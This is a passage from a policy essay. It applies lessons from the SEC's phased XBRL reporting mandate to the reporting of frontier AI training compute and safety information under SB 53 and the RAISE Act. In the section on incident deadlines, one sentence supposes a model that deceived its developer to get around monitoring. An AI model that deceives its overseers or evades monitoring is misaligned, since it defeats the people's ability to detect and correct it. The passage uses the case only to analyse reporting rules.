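California could fill some of the gaps. SB 53 requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider how easily a developer can tell in advance that it is covered and whether outsiders can verify this. Rules for counting computing power would help with both, though the legislature would have to adopt them.

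### The fields a report needs

A regulator could pick one of these rules and ask every company for a total. It would do better to ask for the inputs and let software calculate the total, much as XBRL keeps a number's unit and period alongside its value. The report would need these fields:

| Field | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and the date on which the count stops |
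| Counting rule | Name and edition of the rule |
| Starting point | Any existing model whose weights it used, and the compute behind them |
| Design inputs, for each stage | Parameters used per token, tokens trained on (including repeats) and tokens generated |
| Hardware inputs, for each stage | Chip type and number, seconds of use, peak speed, number format, utilisation and how the developer obtained it |
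| Synthetic data | Compute used to generate it, including discarded samples, and whether the data are public |
| Work outside the total | Compute for abandoned versions, recomputation, teachers and reward models, or "unknown" with a reason |
| Uncertainty | The likely range, and which inputs are forecasts |

For the largest training stage, the developer should report the inputs for both the design formula and the hardware formula. If the first gives 9 × 10^25 operations and the second gives 1.2 × 10^26, an official can ask whether the difference is recomputation or a mistake. This would catch honest errors better than lies because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no current regime independently checks the figures that developers report.

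Reporting the inputs separately would also make the counting rule easier to change. If a regulator later decided to count teacher models or abandoned versions, it could recalculate the totals in old reports wherever developers had supplied the figures, and officials could still compare one year with the next.

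## Staging the detail, the deadlines and the liability

A developer's first report may not give a regulator every input to a compute count in usable form. The SEC expected similar trouble with footnotes, so it made each company tag its accounts in two steps, in addition to having different companies start in different years.

### Blocks first, numbers later

In its first year of structured filing, a company tagged every number in its main statements but tagged each footnote only as a single block of text, which is called block tagging. Software could find the income tax footnote in every company's filing, for example, but a person still had to read each one to find the tax rate.

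From the second year, the company also had to tag its footnotes in detail. The SEC kept the footnote blocks and added three finer levels: a block for each accounting policy in the footnote that lists them, a block for each table, and a separate tag for every amount, including percentages. One figure could have its own tag and also sit inside a tagged table within a tagged footnote. According to CFO, a publication for finance executives, the change raised the number of tagged elements from 300 to 3,000.

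The SEC required much less detailed tagging for text than for numbers. It made tags on individual statements in the footnotes optional, and it required no tags on executive pay or management's discussion of the results. One commenter thought investors would get more from tags on management's discussion than from detailed tags in the footnotes, but the SEC wanted more experience before requiring them.

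Many commenters objected to tagging every amount. Some expected it to take more work than the SEC had estimated, or to produce so many custom tags that nobody could compare the results. Others suggested phasing in the detail, or limiting it to the data investors used most or to the most standardised footnotes. The SEC kept its plan and counted on better software and some extra time to ease the burden.

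These alternatives deserved more attention. In a year of block tagging, companies learned to use the software and submit a file, but they got little practice in choosing between thousands of tags because each footnote needed only one. The number of tags then rose about tenfold in a single filing. The SEC's economists later found that companies that relied heavily on custom tags used most of them in the footnotes, though most of the numbers are also there.

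### Extra time for the first attempts

A company had 30 extra days to submit the tagged version of its first report, and the same extension for its first detailed tagged version. The ordinary version was still due on time. Some commenters wanted the extra days for every filing in the first two years, and a few wanted a permanent lag of four days or more so that tagging would not take time from finishing the accounts. Others replied that late data would be less useful, and the SEC agreed.

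The SEC also let companies start with a quarterly report. Its original dates would have made many of the largest companies start with an annual report, which is longer and more widely read. Most commenters preferred a quarterly start, partly because companies could find mistakes before the annual report and reuse the tags in it. Some service providers said either report would take about the same effort while each footnote was still tagged as a single block. They may well have been right, but a mistake in a quarterly report does less harm.

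Two hardship exemptions covered companies that still could not file on time. A company with unexpected technical difficulties automatically got six more business days, and one that faced undue burden or expense could apply in writing for a longer extension.

### Two years of limited liability

Tagging created a new legal risk, because a company could print the right number in its accounts and attach the wrong tag to it. The SEC limited this risk with a temporary rule, Rule 406T. While the rule applied, the tagged file did not count as filed under several provisions that investors use to sue over false statements. Anti-fraud law still covered the file, but a company was not liable for a tagging error if it had tried in good faith to follow the rules and corrected the error promptly after learning of it.

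A correction automatically counted as prompt if the company made it within 24 hours or by 9:30 a.m. on the next business day, whichever was later, so a company that found an error on Friday afternoon could fix it on Monday morning. A company lost the protection if it knew about an error and didn't correct it.

The rule's protection from liability could cover a company that tagged a loss as a gain, but never one that had overstated its profit. Mayer Brown's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Use of Interactive Data for Financial Reporting* (2009) explains that a company remained liable for the substance of its financial statements in either format.

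The protection lasted 24 months from the date a company first had to file, and ended for everyone on 31 October 2014. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Adopts Rules Requiring Filing of Financial Statements in Interactive XBRL Format* describes this time limit as the one major change from the proposal. For companies on the calendar year, the stages fell roughly as follows, ignoring the extra days:

| Group | First tagged report | First detailed report | Protection ended |
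|---|---|---|---|
| Float above $5 billion | August 2009 | August 2010 | August 2011 |
| Other large accelerated filers | August 2010 | August 2011 | August 2012 |
| Everyone else using US GAAP | August 2011 | August 2012 | August 2013 |

Commenters who wanted looser terms argued that tagging was new, and that companies had little reason to cheat when anyone could compare the tagged file with the original. Some thought a company should be liable only if it meant to mislead, and one warned that people would go to court over what counted as good faith. The SEC responded by changing the proposed "good faith and reasonable attempt" to a "good faith attempt". Another commenter wanted stricter terms from the start, and others wanted liability to increase later. The SEC agreed to increase liability later, reasoning that companies would get better at tagging and that the threat of liability would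 help keep the data reliable.

Setting an end date for the liability protection was a good idea, since permanent protection gives companies little reason to improve. But half of the 24 months covered the easy stage, so most companies had only about a year to practice with detailed footnotes while protected. In 2013, users were still complaining about errors as the protection ran out, according to Treasury & Risk's *Training Wheels Off for XBRL* (2013).

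The fixed date in 2014 also made no allowance for companies that started late. Foreign companies that used international accounting standards could not begin until the SEC approved a list of tags for them. *Heads Up — XBRL* (Bolton, Naumann and Kolber, 2013) pointed out that the SEC had still not approved one in September 2013. If approval took another 14 months, those companies would start with full liability.

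The two kinds of phasing also concentrated a lot of work in the same months. In August 2011, about 8,700 companies started tagging just as about 1,000 others moved to detailed footnotes. RAAS Consulting (2013) roughly estimated that the total work grew from 500 units in 2009 to 3,000 in 2010 and more than 50,000 in 2013, assuming that detail tagging adds three times the effort of basic tagging. About a fifth of the 2013 figure is for outside checks that the SEC did not require. The multiplier was a guess, but the growth would have been steep with any plausible one.

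### No audit and no signature

Auditors check a company's annual statements, and its chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify its periodic reports. The SEC excluded the tagged file from both requirements and set no end date for either exclusion.

Supporters argued that officers should not have to certify a file no human can read, and that certification would cost more than it was worth to investors. Two commenters worried that people would trust the data less without certification or an audit, and one wanted certification to start after two years. Audit firms generally opposed a compulsory audit of the tags, although they would have earned fees from it. They feared that investors would assume an auditor had checked the tags when nobody had. Companies could still choose to pay for a check. Bolton and colleagues noted that management still had to consider tagging when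 it evaluated the company's disclosure controls.

The SEC could do this because auditors had already checked the same annual figures in the ordinary version of the filing, and officers had signed for them. A training-run report would have no audited, signed original behind it, so a named executive should sign it from the beginning, even if audits come later. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, which would have given the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The enacted law does not require audits.

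### A two-year schedule for training runs

A schedule for AI could follow the same pattern, with the basic facts about each model in place of the main statements and the safety information in place of the footnotes. Suppose that every developer above the threshold starts in the same quarter and files one report each quarter, with an entry for each significant model:

| Reports | Separate fields | Blocks of text under fixed headings | Relief |
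|---|---|---|---|
| First to fourth | Model name and version; dates of training, first internal use and release; total training compute, with the counting rule and likely range; chip type and number; any existing model it started from or learned from | Tests for dangerous abilities; safeguards; protection of the weights; internal use; overall judgment of risk | 30 extra days for the structured version of the first report; protection for honest errors in filling in fields |
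| Fifth to eighth | As before, plus compute inputs for each training stage; synthetic data and abandoned work; conditions and score for each test; share of computing used by internal models | As before, with each table as its own block and the risk argument split into means, motive and opportunity | 30 extra days for the structured version of the fifth report; the same protection |
| Ninth onwards | As before | As before | Full liability, except for fields less than a year old |

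Total compute comes first because a developer must already estimate it to know whether the rule applies. The inputs for each stage can wait, but the agency should publish the list of those fields at the start, because a developer that has not measured its chips' utilisation during a run may be unable to work it out a year later. For runs that began before the rule, a developer could enter "unknown" with a reason.

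The safety information starts as text because nobody has settled the definitions. *Regulating the Frontier*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute (2026), argues that mandatory transparency is a sensible first step because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good reason to start with blocks of text but a weaker reason to keep them, because after four rounds of reports from at most 15 developers, officials will have seen how each company describes its tests and can write the new fields to match. The second step should also be much smaller than the SEC's tenfold increase.

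The first-year blocks must still contain complete information. The SEC could leave footnotes as blocks without losing anything, because accounting standards already determined what went into them. An AI developer could fill a block on dangerous abilities with one sentence saying it had tested the model and found the risk acceptable. The rule therefore has to list, from the first report, what belongs under each heading, including scores and test conditions. It should postpone only the requirement to split that information into fields.

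Liability protection needs similar care. Under the SEC's rule, anyone who doubted a tagged figure could check it against the ordinary filing, where the company was fully liable for the number. An AI form may be the only place the figure appears. The protection should cover a wrong unit, a figure in the wrong field or an honest misreading of a new counting rule, but not leaving out a model or misstating a test result.

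The 24-hour correction period would also be too short for some errors. An accountant can fix a misplaced minus sign in a minute, but recounting the compute for several training stages could take days. The developer could instead have one business day to tell the agency about the error and two weeks to correct it.

A developer that first crosses the threshold in the fourth year could go straight to the full form. Under the SEC's rule, a company whose first tagged report covered a period ending after mid-June 2012 had to tag its footnotes in detail immediately, though it still had the 30 extra days. But the newcomer should have its own two years of liability protection, which it would not get under a single cut-off date like the SEC's. The agency could count affiliates as one company to stop an established developer from starting another two years through a new subsidiary.

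### When 30 days matters

During the SEC's 30-day grace period, investors lacked only the convenience of tagged data, because they already had the ordinary report. A delay does more harm when officials have no other source for the information.

Anthropic made Mythos Preview available inside the company on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. If quarterly reports were due 40 days after the end of the quarter, roughly the deadline for the largest listed companies, the first report to cover the model would be due on 10 May. With 30 extra days, it could arrive on 9 June. Officials who relied on the report would then have learned about the model 105 days after its internal use began and two months after the announcement.

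The grace period accounts for only 30 of those days. Waiting for the quarter to end takes 35 and preparing the report takes 40, so dropping the grace period would not solve the problem. The developer should instead send a short notice within a few days of starting to use a new model internally, giving the model's name, the date and a rough compute figure. The quarterly report can then supply the rest.

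Incident reports should have no grace period. New York's deadline is 72 hours, so 30 extra days would make it 11 times as long. By then, a thief could have copied stolen weights many times. An agency can still accept a few plain sentences by the deadline and the completed form later, much as the SEC required the readable accounts on time and the tagged ones within 30 days.

### Deadlines and good faith in current laws

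California's law requires a transparency report no later than a model's release, according to AGORA's copy, and gives first-time filers no extra time. The EU gave companies relief by imposing no fines in the first year of its duties for general-purpose models. This is simpler than Rule 406T, but it protects careless companies as well as careful ones.

For incidents, the event that starts the clock can matter as much as the deadline. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours from a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. Suppose a developer finds signs in its logs that a model has deceived it to get around monitoring, and takes 20 days to confirm this. If discovery means confirmation, the report would be due in California by day 35, but it could be due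 in New York by day 3 if the logs alone were enough for a reasonable belief. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

According to another analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Under the narrowed category for stolen weights, a developer does not have to report a theft until someone is hurt, so the reporting period may start months after the theft or never.

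Both states let their agencies accept reports under an equivalent federal standard instead, but Davis Polk (2026) found that no such standard existed.

The same late amendments added California's good-faith exception, and New York has a similar one. They differ from the SEC's in almost every respect:

| | SEC's Rule 406T | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| What it excuses | Errors in tagging | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about following their own safety framework |
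| What the company must show | A good-faith attempt | Good faith, and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances |
| Duty to correct | Promptly after learning of the error | None stated |
| End date | 24 months after the company's start, and no later than October 2014 | None |

The states were right to keep the word "reasonable", which the SEC dropped. Catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment, and without a reasonableness test a developer could escape liability for a foolish statement by sincerely believing it. The states also did not need an end date, because honest experts will still disagree about these risks in two years.

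The missing duty to correct is harder to defend. A developer might publish a reasonable statement that its model cannot help make a biological weapon, and learn a month later that it can. Leaving the statement up might no longer count as good faith, but neither exception makes this clear. California allows but does not require a developer to amend an incident report when it learns more. A training-run rule could borrow the SEC's condition and protect a developer that makes an honest mistake about safety only if it corrects the mistake promptly.

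## Estimating the cost and keeping it down

Reporting costs more when reports have more fields and are filed more often. The SEC published a cost forecast with its 2009 rule, and several groups later asked companies or their suppliers how much the companies were actually paying. Much less evidence exists on the cost of AI reporting, where testing models and giving away secrets are likely to cost more than filling in a form.

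### The SEC's forecast

The SEC estimated the average cost of one tagged filing at each stage of the phase-in. "Schedules" are supporting tables that some companies file with their accounts.

| Filing | Main statements | Footnotes | Schedules | Software and filing agents | Website posting | Total | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, footnotes as blocks | $31,370 | $1,750 | $250 | $6,140 | $1,000 | $40,510 | $82,220 |
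| Later, footnotes as blocks | $4,310 | $1,750 | $250 | $6,140 | $1,000 | $13,450 | $21,340 |
| First with detailed footnotes | $4,310 | $17,500 | $1,750 | $6,140 | $1,000 | $30,700 | $60,150 |
| Later with detailed footnotes | $4,310 | $8,750 | $875 | $6,140 | $1,000 | $21,075 | $37,940 |

At four filings a year, a company could expect to pay about $77,900 in its first year, $90,900 in its second and $81,300 in each later year. The table's unadjusted figures would give slightly higher totals for the first two years, about $80,900 and $93,900, because the table adds $1,000 for website posting to every filing, while the SEC meant it as a yearly cost. At the upper bounds, the first two years would cost about $143,000 and $171,000.

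Most of the cost was staff time, which the SEC valued at $250 an hour, the rate for an outside accountant. It expected the main statements to take 125 hours the first time and 17 hours after that. The second year cost more because of the footnotes, which accounted for $43,750 that year, up from $7,000 in the first.

The SEC expected that by the fifth year, 10,229 companies would spend about 2.6 million hours and $284 million in outside fees. With the hours valued at $250 each, the total is roughly $930 million a year, which helps explain later attempts to exempt small companies.

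### A forecast from 22 volunteers

The estimates for the main statements and for software came from a questionnaire that the SEC sent to 35 companies in its voluntary program. Only 22 replied, about 0.2% of the companies that would eventually have to file. More than 88% of the respondents were large accelerated filers, a class that made up 15% of all filers. Five were in XBRL-related businesses, and excluding them raised the average cost by 20%.

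To get its upper bounds, the SEC left out those five and allowed for a 1% chance that such a small sample had understated the true cost by up to 80%. That was a reasonable way to handle a small sample. The bigger problem was that few of the volunteers had tagged any footnotes, so the SEC had to guess how long a company's first detailed tagging would take. It proposed 100 hours, then cut this to 70 when it made tags on narrative text optional.

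Commenters' own guesses varied widely. One suggested 80 hours, others expected hundreds, and one thought the SEC's estimate was too low by a factor of ten. At 1,000 hours, the footnotes in a single filing would have cost $250,000, about four times the upper bound for the whole filing. The high guesses probably included the narrative tags that the SEC later dropped, but nobody had data to settle the question.

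The estimate for software and filing agents was also shaky. Some volunteers did the work themselves, some hired an agent and many did both, so the SEC combined all their spending into one average of $6,140 per filing. One provider was already offering a flat fee of $1,995.

### What companies said they paid

In 2013 the research arm of Financial Executives International, an association of corporate finance executives, surveyed companies about their tagging costs. Singh (2017) reports in *The Cost of Structured Data* that 442 companies responded. According to the SEC (2018), the median company needed 25 hours to prepare the tagged data for its latest annual filing and 15 hours to review it, and paid outside professionals $8,000 to $10,000.

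At $250 an hour, this comes to $18,000 to $20,000. The SEC's forecast of about $20,000 for a detailed filing, excluding website posting, was close for the typical company. But the SEC had expected about 55 hours of staff time and $6,140 in fees, and companies used less of their own time and bought more help than that.

The comparison is rough, because an annual report is the longest filing of the year and medians don't show how high the largest costs are. Singh reports that large accelerated filers spent an average of $21,000 on outside services alone. The association had little reason to understate the costs, because its members had to pay for tagging and it later opposed the move to Inline XBRL.

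Small companies seem to have paid much less than the forecast. XBRL US (2014) and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which launched XBRL, collected prices from 14 filing agents that served 1,299 small companies, about a third of all small listed companies. Of these companies, 69% paid $10,000 or less for a full year of outsourced tagging and filing, 8% paid more than $25,000, and none paid more than $50,000.

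The two organisations repeated the survey for 2017 with 13 agents and 1,032 companies. The average cost had fallen from $10,000 to $5,476 a year, according to AICPA's *XBRL Cost Study reveals lower than expected filing costs* (2026). The SEC had forecast $24,560 a year for outside fees alone.

Both sponsors promote XBRL, and their figures came from agents who sell tagging and had agreed to answer. More importantly, the figures leave out staff time, since someone at the company still has to check the agent's work. Suppose a small company spent 15 hours reviewing each of its four filings a year. That is probably too high, because 15 hours was the median for annual reports at companies of all sizes. Review would then cost $15,000 a year, nearly three times the average fee. The total for 2017 would be about $20,500, still only a quarter of the $81,300 the SEC expected.

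### Why the cost fell

Part of the saving came from practice. The SEC's volunteers needed 85% less time to tag their main statements for their second filing than for their first. The price of outside help also fell as more tagging providers entered the market. XBRL International's *AICPA Findings Reveal 45% Drop in XBRL Costs for Small Companies* (2018) attributes this to a more efficient process that let vendors compete harder.

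At first, many companies or their agents copied numbers from the finished report, tagged the copy and checked that the two versions matched. Integrated software later let companies produce both versions from the same source, which removed the copying and much of the checking. Companies could also avoid some charges by finishing earlier, because agents billed extra for last-minute changes.

Singh, writing for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, recommends cutting costs further by tagging in-house, using Inline XBRL and creating fewer custom tags. In the paper's most striking example, the conglomerate United Technologies needed about 80 hours for its first tagged document and later only about four. But the four hours were for an earnings release during the voluntary program, before anyone had to tag footnotes in detail. The CFA Institute's members also use the data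 without paying to produce it, and Singh's case studies are all successes.

In-house tagging probably makes sense for a company like United Technologies. Small companies said in the 2013 survey that they expected to outsource more, and at $5,476 a year that seems reasonable. The SEC was less hopeful than Singh about Inline XBRL. It expected some savings over time but no significant change in the overall cost of compliance.

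The SEC removed a requirement, in place since 2009, that companies also post their tagged files on their own websites. The SEC estimated that this took four hours of work a year and admitted at the time that the benefits were hard to quantify. People use tagged data to compare companies, and collecting it this way could mean visiting hundreds of websites.

In 2018 the SEC stopped requiring companies to post tagged data on their own websites, because people were getting it from EDGAR or from commercial services. Every commenter who addressed the question agreed. One mutual fund company said that an average of three people a month looked at the tagged summaries on its site. The requirement may have cost the approximately 8,300 companies filing annual and quarterly reports a total of around $8 million a year. The cost to each company was low, which is probably why the requirement lasted nine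 years.

California similarly requires AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites. An agency that wants people to compare developers should host the files itself in one place.

### The bill for reporting a training run

The closest thing to an official estimate for frontier AI is in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024), which gives 5,000 hours a year for all companies together but no dollar figure. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides those hours among 15 companies, the most that Commerce expected to cover, and gets 333 each. At the SEC's hourly rate, that is about $83,000 a year per company, close to the SEC's forecast for a listed company. If only five companies had to report, it would be $250,000 each.

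Industry groups thought 5,000 hours was far too low. CCIA (2024), an association of computer and communications companies, also wanted reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and 60 days to answer follow-up questions instead of 30. Rinehart quotes the head of a cryptocurrency payments company who expected costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to answer as a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Like everyone else's, the chatbots' estimates weren't based on experience with the rule, and Rinehart calls all such estimates "heroic", but they suggest that Commerce's figure was more likely to be too low than too high.

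European estimates of compliance costs are easy to find, but they are also easy to misapply to frontier models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats figures of up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs, for complying with the AI Act. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's statistics office estimated about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards. The German figure is for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The 17% figure makes no sense for a frontier model, because 17% of the cost of an $84 million training run would pay about 30 people to work on compliance full time for a year.

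The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of compliance specifically for general-purpose models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The estimate is about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, or 0.07% of the investment needed to build it. The analysis uses a draft of the Act that was more demanding than the other versions under negotiation. But it makes the percentage look smaller by counting the full price of the chips as part of the investment, although a developer can reuse them for other models.

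Official estimates of the cost of complying with SB 53 and the RAISE Act are hard to find. The California figures that Rinehart discusses, such as 120 hours for a company's first risk assessment, are for privacy rules that cover up to 52,000 ordinary businesses. The full duties under both AI laws apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Compliance costs of $1 million a year would be less than 0.2% of their revenue, though New York will also charge large developers to cover the cost of running its new office.

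These sums should be compared with the cost of training. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training a frontier model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a single large run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. Kaplan disclosed that outsiders had overestimated the compute used for most of Anthropic's recent models, so both estimates may be too high.

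A cheaper run is a tougher test because any given reporting cost is a larger share of its total. The example run of 30,000 chips for 39 days uses about 28 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, it costs $84 million, or $90,000 an hour. The table compares the estimates with the cost of that run, assuming $250 an hour for staff and $1.15 to the euro.

| Estimate | Cost | Share of an $84 million run |
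|---|---|---|
| Commerce, divided among 15 companies | $83,000 a year | 0.1% |
| Highest chatbot answer in Rinehart | $285,000 in the first year | 0.3% |
| Payments executive's highest figure | $815,500 a year | 1.0% |
| The Future Society, including tests | $1.6 million per model | 1.9% |

By Commerce's estimate, a year of reporting would cost the developer less than one hour of the training run. Even if the true cost were five times higher, it would be a poor reason for a frontier developer to oppose the rule.

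### Forms, tests and secrets

Documentation makes up only about 2% of The Future Society's €1.4 million estimate. The total includes €360,000 for documentation and quality management together, based on European Commission figures from 2021 that estimated documentation alone at €20,000 to €30,000. About three-quarters of the total is for testing, with €644,000 for a five-person internal team working for a little over five months and €410,000 for outside evaluators.

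Putting the documentation into a machine-readable format should add little cost, but AI developers can't expect prices to fall as they did for XBRL. If a filing tool costs $1.5 million to build, each company's share is $150 when 10,000 companies split the cost and $100,000 when 15 do. The agency should therefore build the tool itself, or simply provide an online form.

Tests, however, can be expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running one popular coding test on some models had come to cost thousands of dollars, largely because newer models are bigger and write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer. Running ten tests under four sets of conditions, at $5,000 a run, would cost $200,000 for one version of a model, not including pay for the people who design the tests and interpret the results.

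How much of this is a cost of reporting depends on the rule. A developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities only has to write up the results. A rule that requires new tests, or the same tests on every minor version, could cost many times as much. The extra testing may be worth the money, but lawmakers should count it as a cost of safety testing rather than of reporting.

A rule could require quarterly reports without requiring new tests every quarter. Commerce would have let a company with nothing new to report send a short notice saying so. A training-run rule could likewise let developers carry forward old test results for a model that has not changed. This would give CCIA much of the saving it wanted without making officials wait six months or a year for updates.

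The SEC never had to estimate the cost of revealing secrets, because companies were tagging numbers they had already published. For AI developers, that cost could easily be the largest. In the earlier example, the company spent 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on a version it abandoned. At the same chip price, that would cost about $14 million, enough to pay for about 170 years of reporting at Commerce's estimate. If the company's report explained what went wrong, a competitor that read it could avoid the same mistake.

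The example shows why hours of paperwork are a bad measure of what developers stand to lose. The competitor's saving is not the same as the developer's loss, though, and a good explanation of a failure might make other companies' models safer. The cost depends mostly on who can read the report. California keeps incident reports out of public records partly to protect trade secrets, and publishes only anonymised annual summaries, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

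### Smaller and open-weight developers

Fixed costs are harder on small developers. The Future Society estimates that bringing a model trained with 10^24 FLOP into compliance would cost about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment. That percentage is about 19 times the figure for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

That share could rise quickly as training gets cheaper. At the rates discussed earlier, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million in two years. Commerce's 333 hours would then add about 5% to its cost, and The Future Society's full bill would add more than 50%. A short form that took 40 hours would cost $10,000, or about 0.6%, which is much easier to ask of a small company.

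Open-weight developers have less to lose from disclosing a model's design and parameter count, since anyone can already inspect them, but they may still want to keep their training data and methods private. Many give the model away, so they can't recover the cost of compliance from customers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warned that the Commerce rule could disproportionately burden open-source projects.

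Lawmakers have limited reporting costs partly through exemptions, such as the EU's for open-source models. New York exempts universities to the extent that they do academic research, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. Not asking for the same information twice would lower costs for everyone else. A company that fine-tunes an open model could refer to the original developer's report and describe only what it changed.

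Dropping the safety tests to save money would be unwise, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The government could pay for the tests instead. The Future Society estimates that an outside evaluation of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP costs about €101,000, so ten a year would cost about €1 million.

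## Checking the reports and enforcing the rule

The SEC easily got companies to file tagged data but struggled to get them to file it correctly. Its main sanction applied to missing files but not incorrect ones, and for years its software accepted filings with obvious mistakes. AI developers have a weaker record than these companies of publishing what the law requires, and officials will find it harder to spot errors in their reports.

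### Whether companies filed, and when

The SEC's staff published their first review on 6 October 2009, about a month after the 30-day grace period ended for calendar-year companies. Most of the first group had submitted their files by then, according to the SEC's *Staff Observations From Review of Interactive Data Financial Statements* (2009). Compliance Week reported that nearly 7,000 "non-accelerated filers", the SEC's class for companies with a small public float, started tagging in 2011. The SEC had expected about 8,700 companies in that year's group, but its figure included mid-sized companies and foreign companies that were still waiting for a list of tags, so the gap does not show how many failed to file.

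Some companies still leave the tags out. XBRL International's *Data-quality corner*, which reviews the letters SEC staff send to companies about their filings, lists untagged data among the most common failures. One letter went to SmartMetric in January 2022. The SEC's *Sample Letter to Companies Regarding Their XBRL Disclosures* (2023) opens with an instruction to file an amendment, meant for companies that have sent no tagged data.

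The staff reviews give no figure for late filing, but companies had a good reason not to be late for long. The SEC's *Interactive Data for Financial Reporting* (2017) explains that a company that misses the deadline no longer counts as "current" in its reports. It can't use Form S-3, a short form that lets established companies sell securities quickly by referring to reports already filed, or Form S-8, which covers shares for employees. Holders of the company's restricted shares may also lose access to Rule 144, which lets them resell without registering the sale.

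The company gets all of this back as soon as it submits the data. Form S-3 normally requires a year of reports filed on time, but the SEC decided that late tags alone would not count against that record. Otherwise, a tagged file that arrived one day late could have kept a company from using the form for a year. The penalty lasts as long as the failure does, and the SEC doesn't have to open a case to impose it. But it matters little to a company with no plans to sell shares, and it doesn't apply to bad data, because a file full of wrong tags still counts as submitted.

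### What EDGAR let through

EDGAR checks each tagged file when it arrives. Under the 2009 rule, a major error blocks the tagged file but not the rest of the filing, so investors still get the ordinary accounts on time. Minor errors block neither. Companies can send a test filing first to check for errors. The SEC also planned to use software to look for mathematical errors and compare the tagged data with the ordinary version.

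Passing the check proved very little, because a file could pass without information that the rules required. A tagged file is supposed to contain calculation links, which tell software how the numbers fit together (for example, that gross profit is revenue minus the cost of sales). Without them, software can't easily check the sums. In early 2011 the staff found files with far fewer links than the rules required, and some with none. The SEC's *Staff Observations* of June 2011 acknowledged that missing links did not trigger an error or even a warning. A company could therefore avoid having its arithmetic checked by leaving out the links.

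The problem was still common enough in July 2014 that the SEC sent a letter about it to the chief financial officers of some companies and published a copy. IAS Plus' *SEC staff issues communications to XBRL filers*, an accounting news report on the letter, warned companies that EDGAR's acceptance of a file did not show that the file was complete or met the rules. Companies also remained liable for errors by contractors they hired.

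The bank regulators had already solved this problem in 2005 by refusing reports whose figures did not add up. The SEC has moved towards their approach for data on filing fees. XBRL US (2026) reported that, since 16 March 2026, EDGAR has suspended filings with incorrect or incomplete tagged fee data, where it used to issue a warning. Fees are an easy place to start because software can often calculate the correct fee.

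### Whether the numbers were right

The first staff review found several kinds of error that would recur. Companies created custom tags when the standard list had a suitable one. For example, one company made its own tag for "Salaries, Wages and Benefits" instead of using "Labor and Related Expense". Others used a standard tag that was too narrow, such as "Prepaid Expenses" for a line that also included other assets. Some companies left out numbers that appeared in parentheses, and many entered amounts with the wrong sign.

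The wrong signs often came from trying to make the tagged version look like the printed page. Accountants put brackets around a number to show that the reader should subtract it. In XBRL, the tag for interest expense already marks the number as a cost, so software subtracts it. Suppose a company has $100 million of revenue and $10 million of interest expense. If it enters the interest as −10 to produce the brackets, software subtracts a negative number and gets $110 million instead of $90 million.

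For the second review, the staff used software to survey every filing from June to August 2010. The SEC's *Staff Observations* of November 2010 again reported numbers with the wrong sign, along with too many custom tags, especially in the footnotes. The staff expected companies to fix these problems in their next filings so that later reviews could look at something else. But in June 2011 the staff wrote about companies that had reported negative revenue or attached the wrong unit to their number of employees. The *Staff Observations* of December 2011, published after the smallest companies had started structured filing, said "We continue to see the same issues" and called wrong signs the most common error.

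XBRL US, unlike the staff, published an error rate. CFO reported around autumn 2010 that the consortium's automated check of about 3,400 filings, with 1.6 million tagged facts, had found 18,695 errors. That is about 1.2% of the facts, or 5.5 errors per filing. Both figures are probably too low, because the program could not detect every type of mistake.

The relevant figure depends on how people use the data. Someone who looks up one company's net income has roughly a 1% chance of getting a wrong number. An analyst who scores companies on ten numbers each would have at least one wrong number for about 11% of the companies, if the errors were spread evenly. XBRL US's chief standards officer similarly said that the data were useful but that errors might interfere with complicated analyses.

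The errors were probably not spread evenly. Debreceny and colleagues (2010), in *Does It Add Up?*, checked whether the numbers in the first group's filings added up and found errors in about a quarter of the filings. They looked for a narrower set of mistakes than XBRL US did, so the two results are compatible. Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng (2013), in *XBRL Mandate: Thousands of Filing Errors and So What?*, found that companies made fewer errors per filing as they gained experience. This supports the SEC's view that companies would learn, though the third group's filings show that each new set of companies had to learn the same lessons.

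### Better checks, but no fines

The SEC was gentle with companies at first. The head of its Office of Interactive Disclosure told CFO that "it's not about rapping knuckles" but about helping companies get the data right. That was reasonable in 2010, when companies were still protected from liability for honest tagging errors. But IAS Plus noted that the staff said little about data quality for about two years before the 2014 letter. More companies needed advice in those two years than at any other time, because thousands of small companies were tagging their footnotes in detail for the first time and then losing their liability protection.

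In 2014, a letter to a company about its tags was still rare enough to be news. PLI's blog post for securities lawyers, *XBRL Starting to Bubble-Up to the Comment Letter Surface?*, suggested that the letter to finance chiefs might mark the start of such comments.

Cases of the SEC fining a company for bad tagging are hard to find. By law, the SEC's reports to Congress must summarise the enforcement actions that resulted from using machine-readable data. In the June 2026 report, the SEC lists a 2023 action against a Colombian financial group over bribery, and October 2024 charges against four companies over what they had told investors about cyberattacks. Tagged data helped investigators in each case, but bad tagging was not the offence.

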